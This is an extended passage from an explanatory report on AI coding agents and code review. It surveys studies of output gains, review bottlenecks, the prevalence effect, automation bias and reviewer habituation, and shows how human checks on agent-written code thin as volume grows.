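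Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, compared teams with high and low AI use in 2025. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), the data covered more than 10,000 developers. Teams with high use merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks. Their reviews took 91% longer, their average pull request was 154% larger, and bugs rose 9%. The merged changes had been through whatever review the teams required, so slower review had not stopped the number of merges from nearly doubling, although writers often cite the 91% as proof of a review bottleneck. Teams did not deploy software more often, which suggests that changes either were delayed after merging or were deployed in larger batches.

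Faros's 2026 report found a much greater slowdown. According to a summary by NetForemost, a software company, median review time rose 441% under high AI adoption, and 31% more pull requests were merged without any human review. Slower reviews and skipped reviews evidently occur together in these data too.

LinearB, another analytics company, analysed 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. Larridin, which also writes for buyers of AI tools, reports that those from agents waited 1,055 minutes (almost 18 hours) for a reviewer to start, compared with 201 minutes (a little over three hours) for unassisted ones. The measure isolates the wait for a reviewer, but reviewers with time for one more change may choose to take a colleague's before an agent's, particularly if the agent's is longer or no colleague is waiting for the answer. Larridin cautions that such figures don't prove that review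 is the bottleneck in every organisation.

In its 2026 report, CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests, found that average activity across all projects rose 59% in a year. For the median team, activity rose 15% on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, but fell 7% on the main branch. These teams' changes seem to stall between preparation and merging. Both review and automated testing happen at this stage, and a change that keeps failing its tests may never reach a reviewer. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, has named verification, code review and security as her team's new bottlenecks, and O'Reilly reports that she singled out the automated systems that build and test code.

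Google's DORA programme, which studies how organisations deliver software, found a different pattern in 2025. Organisations that used more AI delivered more software, but less reliably, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026). The higher output is hard to reconcile with review as a firm limit, and the lower stability suggests that the extra changes were not checked well enough. However, the finding is a correlation and does not show what reviewers did.

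In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But they changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes the shift to wider changes in software development. Without this control group, the shift would have looked like an effect of agents. Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found that reviews became slower in firms, which is a reason not to apply either finding to the other setting.

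### Other explanations for the gap

Poor submissions explain part of the delay because repeat reviews take up capacity, but they are better understood as a cause of the review shortage than as a competing explanation. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a longer loop, in which faults that reviewers miss return months later as bug fixes, which also need review. The quality of submissions therefore matters more to how the shortage can be relieved than to whether it exists. Agents that got more changes right the first time would shorten the queue even if no reviewers were added.

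Slow product decisions may also hold back output. In a lecture at Stanford, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that agents now build prototypes so quickly that deciding what to build has become the bottleneck. He sees companies responding by employing fewer engineers per product manager, sometimes only one. His argument is strongest for prototypes, which need little review. If product decisions were the only constraint in established firms, reviewers would have spare time and approvals would come quickly, but Chen and Stratton found busy reviewers and slow approvals. Both stages could still be slow in the same firm, with slow product decisions limiting how many issues there are to resolve.

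Weak demand for new software could explain why so little of the extra code is released, and some direct evidence supports this. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications rose overall, with sharp increases at Apple and Chrome and little change at SourceForge. Yet total use of new applications in their first three months didn't increase on any of the four, and a growing share had almost no users. It isn't clear from the study whether the extra applications were poor or whether users take time to find good ones. Either way, faster review would not have given these developers more users. But weak demand doesn't explain why a pull request inside a firm takes 56% longer to approve.

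Approved changes may also wait for somebody to release them. Octopus Deploy argues that this wait is the real bottleneck, and that studies that identify review as the bottleneck, including a 2026 report by GitLab, miss it because they don't count changes that have yet to reach users. Octopus sells deployment software, so the argument suits its business, but it fits the public GitHub data, where most of the fall came after commits had reached the main branch. Release delays could also be a partial cause in Chen and Stratton's data, because an issue counts as resolved only after deployment, and a delay at that stage would lower their measure of finished work.

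The firms in the Chen and Stratton study may not be typical. They pay to have their engineering measured, and Woodruff suspects that they are more disciplined than most. A disciplined firm is more likely to let changes wait than to merge them unread, so less careful firms could have shorter queues and more faults. Jellyfish reports that, in a separate benchmark of more than 700 companies, 64% generate most of their code with AI assistance. The public projects that Demirer and colleagues studied are very different from the firms, and many belong to people who make only a few commits a week. Output grew much less than code in both studies, so the gap between the two is probably widespread. The evidence that review causes a large part of this gap comes mainly from the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

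Firms may also need time to adjust. DX asks whether the shrinking gains reflect a lasting limit or organisations that haven't yet changed how they work. The successive versions of Chen and Stratton's paper suggest that adjustment plays a part. Jellyfish reported that an early version, covering 500 companies, found no significant increase in features shipped, and said that pull requests in its own data were moving faster. The August 2026 version found a review bottleneck, and its estimates still ruled out an increase in resolved issues of more than 12%. The November version, with five more months of data and a somewhat different set of firms, estimated the increase at 13.7%. More of the extra code was becoming finished work, even though approvals were taking longer than before agents arrived.

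## Why careful reviewers miss errors in mostly good work

Extra output is safe only if reviewers still catch the faults in it. Premise 2 says that checks get worse when people work beyond a certain pace, and experiments on attention suggest that other conditions also make them worse. Even when people can take as long as they like, they miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and they check less carefully when they trust the machine that did the work. As agents improve, faults become rarer and reviewers trust the agents more.

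### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. In code review, flagging a faulty change is a hit, approving it is a miss, and flagging a sound change is a false alarm. The hit rate is also called the detection rate.

Reviewers seldom know for certain that a change is faulty. Reading it leaves them more or less suspicious, and they flag it if their suspicion passes some threshold. Faulty changes arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound ones look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′:

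d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.84. A reviewer who flags 80% of faulty changes and 12% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2. If the same reviewer needed more suspicion before objecting, they might flag 50% of faulty changes and 2% of sound ones. Their d′ would still be about 2, so they would be missing more faults without having lost any skill.

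The following invented figures, for 1,000 changes and a d′ of 2, show why a reviewer might do this.

| Share of changes with a fault | Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low | 80 | 20 | 111 |
| 1% | Low | 8 | 2 | 122 |
| 1% | High | 5 | 5 | 23 |

The low threshold produces fewer than two false alarms for each fault caught when one change in ten is faulty, but 15 when one in a hundred is. Reviewers tired of arguing with authors about sound code have a good reason to raise the threshold, but then they miss half the faults.

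### Long watches

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why trained radar operators were missing German submarines. To find out, he designed the Clock Test, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. For two hours, observers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and reported the rare double steps, which occurred about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the National Academies Press. Psychologists call this loss the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed it, but urging people to be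 especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about whether tired observers lose sensitivity or raise their threshold for reporting a target. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found lower sensitivity in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss could be an illusion. Observers in these tasks make almost no false alarms, so when they raise their threshold, their hit rate falls but their false alarm rate hardly can, and the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity. To test this, they had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, with other animals as lures. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the shift in threshold remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that the illusion occurs but think it goes too far to dismiss every finding of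 lost sensitivity.

The vigilance decrement is weak evidence about code review, because a double step of the clock hand is over in a moment, while a line of code stays on the screen. By 1971 Donald Broadbent, a leading vigilance researcher, had concluded that detection does not decline when the signals stay in view. Complexity may matter too. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. The decrement is more relevant to a developer who watches an agent work in real time than to one who reads a finished pull request.

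### Rare targets

Finished work is more like an X-ray image, which stays in view until the screener decides. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search artificial baggage images for a target. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

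Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common. The frequency of each kind of target also matters. In a baggage-screening game covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had little practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. If the same holds for code, a reviewer who finds naming mistakes every day could still often miss rare security holes.

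According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, one common explanation is that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they call something a target and may also give up searching sooner. Lapses of attention could contribute too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting thoughts.

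A challenge to the original finding held that many misses came from pressing the wrong key. After a long run of empty images, people may press "absent" by habit, and they can catch such mistakes if allowed to correct their last answer. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that making people wait before they answer doesn't eliminate the prevalence effect. Showing searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not help either, and filming them improved detection overall without shrinking the effect.

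Feedback strongly influences how people respond to rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people needed more evidence before reporting a rare target, but only when they were told after each answer whether they had been right. Without feedback, people sorting ambiguous items sometimes broaden a category as real examples become scarce. In a mammography task, feedback that exaggerated misses reversed the usual effect and led people to flag too much.

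Code reviewers mostly get the opposite kind of feedback. An author usually replies to a mistaken objection the same day, whereas a missed fault may surface months later or never. The experiments suggest that such feedback would raise a reviewer's threshold for objecting, although their participants weren't reading code.

### From pictures to code

Code reviewers and baggage screeners both decide when to stop looking, and both are usually right to conclude that nothing is wrong. But a screener knows roughly what a gun looks like. A fault in code is a mismatch between what the code does and what it should do, and may be something missing, such as a permission check that the author forgot. Reviewers can't find such a fault by scanning the screen without first understanding the change. The prevalence effect may also be weaker in complicated material. An earlier meta-analysis, which Caruso and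 colleagues set out to extend, found a smaller effect for simulated baggage than for simple shapes.

Reviewers' expectations also affect what they find in real code. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, changes that contained known security vulnerabilities. Participants who were asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, and adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. Evidently, many reviewers could have found these faults but were not looking for them. Unlike Mackworth's appeals for more attention, which failed, the instruction told people what kind of fault to look for. The experiment did not vary how common faults were, so it supports the role of expectations but does not measure a prevalence effect in code.

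### Trust in a reliable machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated hiring advice, distinguishes two resulting errors: omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice.

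In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a flight simulator, some with a computer that alerted them to problems and some without. When the computer failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same problems without it. Some students also followed the computer's instructions when accurate gauges in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong.

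In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) traced automation bias and complacency to how people allocate attention. Complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's time. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Highly reliable systems make it more likely, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. In one experiment that paper describes, people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

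Relying on a good machine is sometimes reasonable. A reviewer with ten changes to read and time for five has to skip something, and a component that has never failed is a sensible choice. But a good record can also lead reviewers to rely on evidence that doesn't justify their trust. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If the same agent wrote the code and the tests, both may be based on the same misunderstanding.

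Two small experiments found similar behaviour in programmers. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) tracked the eyes of 21 people and found that they looked less at code from GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, than at code written by humans, although the two were about equally readable. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) asked 29 experts to review programs with planted faults. Those who started from an AI-written review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. Both experiments used models that are now far out of date. Better AI reviews would point to more of the serious faults, but they would also give people less reason to look elsewhere.

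Adding a person to a capable AI system can lower accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. For example, people might be right 80% of the time, the AI 90% and the pair 87%. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was more accurate than the person. When the person was more accurate, the combination tended to beat both.

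Approving or rejecting a change is a decision task, so the finding is a warning for code review, but it does not show that review makes code worse. In most of these experiments, the person and the AI answered the same question and the person had the final say, so overruling a correct AI produced a wrong answer. A reviewer who wrongly objects to a sound change usually causes a delay, and the change's author can argue back.

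### How better agents can let more faults through

The prevalence effect and automation bias suggest that reviewers catch a smaller share of faults as agents improve. Suppose a firm switches to agents that make a tenth as many faults per change, and uses them to produce ten times as many changes. The rates below are illustrative.

| | Old agents | Better agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 10,000 |
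| Share with a serious fault | 10% | 1% |
| Faulty changes | 100 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| Faults caught | 80 | 50 |
| Faults missed | 20 | 50 |
| Faults missed per 1,000 changes | 20 | 5 |

The better agents submit the same number of faulty changes, so the number of missed faults rises only because reviewers catch a smaller share. Each change is a quarter as likely to contain a fault that reviewers miss, which is better for a firm that measures harm per change but worse for one that can tolerate only a fixed total amount of harm.

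The outcome depends on how many changes the agents produce and what share of faults reviewers catch. If the better agents produced 4,000 changes instead of 10,000, reviewers would miss 20 faults, the same as before. They would also miss only 20 faults in 10,000 changes if they kept catching 80% of them, but the reviewer with a d′ of 2 would then raise about 1,220 false alarms instead of 225.

The firm might not notice the problem, because it sees only the faults its reviewers catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes this point about institutions that review AI output, such as patent offices and courts. In the example, reviewers report 50 faults instead of the previous 80, and a manager could easily take the drop as proof that the new agents have solved the problem.

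### Lines per hour

Much of the usual advice on how fast to review code comes from a study of 2,500 reviews by 50 programmers at Cisco over ten months. SmartBear, which sells code review software, published it in 2006 in Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. SmartBear later recommended reviewing 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour.

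At 400 lines an hour, each engineer on the OpenAI project described earlier would need nearly six hours a day just to read an equal share of the agents' changes.

The Cisco study is better treated as a record of past reviews than as a general rule. The vendor had an interest in the subject. The researchers also did not know how many defects the code contained, so they could not calculate a detection rate. Reviewers may have read some changes quickly because those changes had few defects.

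Patent examination provides better evidence about time pressure. Examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. Naito cites research showing that they then search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less valid on average. Promoted examiners also have more experience, which should improve their work, so the reduced time is more likely to be the cause of the decline. This supports premise 2 for a job that, like code review, requires a person to understand a document before judging it.

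### Planting known faults

To measure a detection rate, a team has to know where the faults are. It can plant some itself, as Reid and colleagues recommend, and count how many its reviewers catch. Many countries require something similar in airports. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low have to take more training, as Becker and colleagues explain.

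If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults, their estimated detection rate is 80%, though with such a small sample the true rate could be between about 67% and 89%. If they also find 12 real faults over the same period, then at that rate there were probably about 15 in total, and they missed about three. This assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. If planted faults are easier to find, the team will underestimate how many real ones it misses.

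Planting faults also changes what it measures, because it makes faults more common. If 1% of changes carry a real fault and the team plants one in every 50 changes, reviewers see faults three times as often as before and may become more alert. Planting one in every 500 would have less effect on them, but the 20 reviewers in the earlier example, who read 80 changes a day, would then need more than a year to see 50 planted faults.

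Planting faults could be worthwhile for the extra alertness alone, even if they aren't used to measure anything. Becker and colleagues tested this on students searching for a letter T among Ls. In each session, the researchers mixed 50 planted targets, with feedback, into 250 ordinary trials. The students found more of the real targets, and false alarms did not rise. Earlier experiments with bursts of trials in which targets were common also improved detection but raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In breast screening, planted cases did no better than having two people read every image, according to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

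In a follow-up by Becker and colleagues, students searched for either a T or an O, and for some of them every planted target was the same letter. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A software team can plant only the kinds of fault it already knows about, so its reviewers could score well on those while missing a kind of mistake that agents have only recently begun to make.

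A count of planted faults caught also doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer who objected to every change would catch all 50, so the team has to record objections to sound changes too. Someone must also track every planted fault and remove it before release, because the faults are real and a reviewer who misses one has approved it. Airports don't have this problem because the test weapon is only an image projected onto the X-ray of the bag.

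## How reviewers behaved as AI-written code multiplied

Few software teams plant faults in their own code to test reviewers, so most evidence about reviewers at work comes from code platforms' records, which show who submitted a change, who approved it, how long that took and what people wrote. Researchers can tell from these records whether anyone reviewed a change and how much they commented, but not how many faults the reviewer missed.

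### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed records come from a company that He and colleagues followed from January 2024 to April 2026. It sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set its engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Engineers had no spending limit on AI coding tools.

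He and colleagues had 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, and logs of when most of them started using AI. Early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the tools' effect. The researchers instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. This is called a staggered difference-in-differences design, because people adopt at different times. They estimated that AI had raised a typical developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The company's unadjusted figure doubled, from 21 pull requests a month per active developer to 44.

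The study's design supports the finding about output better than the findings about review. The whole company shared one review process, so there was no unaffected group of reviewers for comparison, and He and colleagues report the changes in review only as trends. Those trends are large, though. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled.

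| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive review (a person wrote a comment) | 39% | 21% |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more careful reviewing than before, even though the share of pull requests that received it fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. Of the first 100, 39 received a substantive review, compared with about 65 of the later 310. That increase of two-thirds roughly matches the growth in the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

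Reviewers probably had a fairly fixed amount of attention and quickly approved the changes they couldn't read carefully. A reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. But if reviewers had read twice as many changes with the same care, they should also have commented on about twice as many, unless the code had become much better.

Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes that the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments from people, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. This suggests that reviews became thinner because of the total review load.

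Waiting times support the same interpretation. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all changes took more than 66 hours from the first saved edit to merging. That figure later fell, but changes that received a substantive review stayed slow. The slowest tenth of those took more than 63 hours before the rush, 114 at the peak and about 73 in 2026. The company had shortened its overall delays by giving a smaller share of changes a substantive review, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically.

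### What merge and revert rates leave out

As reviews became thinner, the share of reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. The share of pull requests that were merged also fell, from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence about quality because those same thinner reviews decided what was merged.

A steady revert rate is only weak evidence that reviewers still catch serious faults. Some faults go unnoticed, and developers often repair the ones they notice with a new change instead of a revert, especially if other code already depends on the faulty part. Most reverts may also have nothing to do with serious faults. At the rates assumed earlier, 0.5% of changes pass review with a serious fault. If reviewers catch 50% of serious faults instead of 75%, that share doubles to 1%. If developers promptly revert a third of these changes, and also revert 2% of all changes for other reasons,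 the revert rate rises from 2.17% to 2.33%. Ordinary monthly variation could easily hide a rise that small.

He and colleagues also estimate that by April 2026, AI use had raised the average developer's bug fixes to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. The extra fixes could mean that new code contained more faults or that developers finally had time to fix old ones, and the researchers had no bug reports to help them distinguish between the two. AI tools also write more consistent titles than people do, which makes their fixes easier to count.

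The researchers also checked what authors did in the week after merging a change. After an AI-written change, they were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They were busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repairs. However, the test misses fixes by anyone other than the original author and can't link a fix to the change that made it necessary. These measures support little more than He et al.'s conclusion that quality did not suddenly drop.

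### Rising approval of agents' code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, asked whether individual reviewers become more lenient as they get used to agents. They picked out 400 people from public GitHub records for January to July 2025 who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They then divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest.

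| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The 14.5-point rise compares the start of the record with the end. Comparing each reviewer's earlier half with their later half gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the two halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving. The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, probably because changes waited longer before anyone opened them.

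Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation: people inspect less closely after many uneventful reviews. The main alternative is justified trust, where reviewers approve more because the agents' work has improved or because they have learned which changes are safe. Both explanations can produce the same review record. The invented figures below use the earlier reviewer with a d′ of 2, who at first flags 80% of faulty changes and 12% of sound ones.

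| Out of 100 changes | At first | If the code improves | If the reviewer demands more evidence before objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes submitted | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Objections | 46 | 26 | 26 |
| Approvals | 54 | 74 | 74 |
| Faulty changes approved | 10 | 4 | 25 |

Approvals rise from 54 to 74 whether the code has improved or the reviewer has become more lenient. But the number of faulty changes approved falls from 10 to 4 in the first case and rises to 25 in the second.

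Yu and colleagues use review comments to separate the explanations. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose approval rate stayed steady wrote about as many. The researchers argue that if trust were justified, people would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. But comments mostly record what a reviewer wanted changed, so better code would produce fewer comments even from someone who read every line.

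Timing also suggests that better agents don't explain the trend. If they did, approval should follow the calendar, but in the researchers' models it followed the number of agent changes a person had already reviewed. But experience can also improve the code, because many people review changes they asked an agent to make, and they may learn to give better instructions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that for 40% of agent-written pull requests in another set of public projects, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent.

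Yu and colleagues can rule out the simpler explanations that agent-written changes got smaller over the period or that reviewers became more lenient towards everyone. In January reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's, at 31% and 38%. By June they approved agents' changes about ten points more often, and their approval of people's changes had fallen to 29%. This comparison is still imperfect, because developers may have been giving routine work to agents and keeping the harder changes for themselves.

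Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied the wording of about 10,000 comments from the same reviews. The comments stayed as varied, as technically specific and as likely to ask for something as before, and their average length hardly changed, so reviewers were writing fewer comments of the same kind. That fits justified trust somewhat better than it fits reviewers only going through the motions, who might be expected to write vaguer or more repetitive comments. However, a reviewer who approves a change without reading it leaves no comment to analyse.

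Habituation and justified trust could also occur together, since the prevalence effect implies that people miss more faults as better code makes faults rarer. Separating the two would require an independent measure of the quality of the agents' code, early and late, which Yu and colleagues did not have.

### Agent changes that no person reviews

Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in their sample had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. They present this as a conflict with Yu and colleagues' habituation finding, but that study examined how people judged the changes they reviewed, not how many changes got a reviewer. Human reviews could have become more common while each one became lighter.

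Other counts of unreviewed changes vary widely. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, in projects that were owned by organisations or had at least ten stars (GitHub bookmarks). Of these, 44% had no human reviewer. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, both coding tools, but these figures are rough because there were so few pull requests per tool.

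*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* compares changes written by AI agents and by people within the same projects. About 71% of the agents' changes had a recorded review, but AI was the only reviewer for 58% of those. A person therefore left a visible review on roughly 30% of the agents' changes. AI was also the only reviewer for 53% of the reviewed changes that people had written.

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies define a review. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review was more common for agents' changes than for people's when they counted the developer who invoked the agent as a reviewer, and less common when they counted that developer as an author checking their own work. That developer may know exactly what the change should do but, having written the agent's instructions, may also share its misunderstanding. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*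 (2026) found that 78% of merged agent changes were submitted and merged by the same account, compared with 58% of merged human changes.

The number of comments is also an ambiguous measure of how carefully people review code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that about 26% of the review comments people left on agents' changes were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on changes by people. A developer can write "fix the failing test" without having read the code, and it still counts as a review comment.

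In some projects, people are stricter with agents than with one another. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines five repositories in which someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' changes and 53% of people's. Changes with such approval almost always merged, whoever had written them. Without it, 61% of people's changes merged, usually because the author merged them, compared with 12% of agents' changes. In one repository, the same deletion of code merged when a person submitted it but stalled when a bot account did. A high rate of unreviewed merges may therefore reflect a project's old habits as much as its trust in agents.

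### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample at the same company. Of the survey respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 53% said they now had less patience and focus for reviewing, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

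Most respondents (62%) also agreed that reviewing felt less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed. Authors sometimes paste a reviewer's comments into an agent and send back whatever it produces, and one interviewee felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs". Fewer respondents (43%) agreed that review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, and 38% disagreed.

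In the clearest shift, 71% of respondents said they now focused more on higher-level matters, such as the design and purpose of a code change, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI review had already removed small errors. Others had little choice because large changes were arriving too fast to read closely. Authors also left more of the higher-level work to reviewers. Of the respondents, 44% said authors discussed designs with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. Another question found that 49% thought authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said this happened less often.

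Reviewers who concentrate on design can miss small errors with large effects. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. In the survey, 40% of respondents said they saw subtly incorrect code more often than before, and 26% said less often.

Nearly half of survey respondents said descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, and only a fifth said more often. Interviewees complained that code authors ignored their comments and wasted their time, but respondents on balance said both had become less common. The researchers suggest that people with the heaviest review loads may meet careless authors more often. The survey may also overstate frustration, because only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints had more reason to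 answer.

The developer forum posts collected in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) are harsher. One team of six reviewers was receiving 30 pull requests a day. Another reviewer complained of being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The paper found these posts by searching for the phrase "AI slop", which guaranteed a critical sample, so they can't show how common these experiences are.

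The risk in the second complaint is real, though. Reviewers used to be the second people to read a change, after its author. Suppose that authors who read their own code catch half of its serious faults before submitting it, and reviewers catch 75% of the rest. One fault in eight gets through. If authors stop reading their code, one in four gets through, even though reviewers still catch 75% of the faults that reach them.

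### Why reviews thinned in some places and slowed in others

Reviews became less thorough at He and colleagues' company, while at the 655 firms that Chen and Stratton studied they became slower and drew more comments. The most convincing explanation for the difference is how much the volume of code grew relative to the number of reviewers. At the 655 firms, review labour grew about as fast as the code, so people could keep reading at their old pace. At He and colleagues' company, monthly lines of code per developer rose to about 2.4 times their earlier level and the number of active developers rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level, so 1.5 times as many reviewers had roughly 3.5 times as much code to review. Each reviewer would have needed more than twice as many hours to read all of it as before.

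Public AI research projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. By June 2026, human comments had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. If these rates are per thousand lines, people wrote about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, but over nearly three times as much code. This is a rough estimate because it combines medians from different groups. But comments also fell sharply on changes without signs of AI use, which again suggests that the amount of code to review matters more than who or what wrote it.

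Differences in measurement also make the findings look more different than they are. At He and colleagues' company, changes that got a careful reviewer took longer than before, much as at the 655 firms, but many other changes got no human reviewer. An average over reviewed changes would show the longer times but leave out the changes that no person reviewed. Comment counts can also mislead, because automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments at that company. If the researchers hadn't removed those comments, discussion would have appeared to grow while people were commenting on a smaller share of changes.

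Some studies compare how reviewers handle AI-written changes and other changes. LeadDev describes a study of 3.52 million changes at a large technology company, in which AI-written changes drew 1.92 times as many comment threads that blocked merging. By contrast, LinearB figures cited by Augment Code, which sells coding agents, show reviewers finishing AI-written changes twice as fast once they had started. Because neither comparison tracks reviewers over time, they don't show whether reviewers have become more or less careful since agents arrived.

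Company policy probably contributed too. An engineer whose employer counts merged pull requests has a reason to approve a colleague's change quickly and hope for the same in return. Chen and Stratton's average covers hundreds of firms with different policies, and some may resemble He and colleagues' company. At the other extreme, some projects have few changes to review. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes small teams that handled dozens of agent-written pull requests with a single reviewer throughout, and notes that few projects have found out at what point that arrangement stops working.

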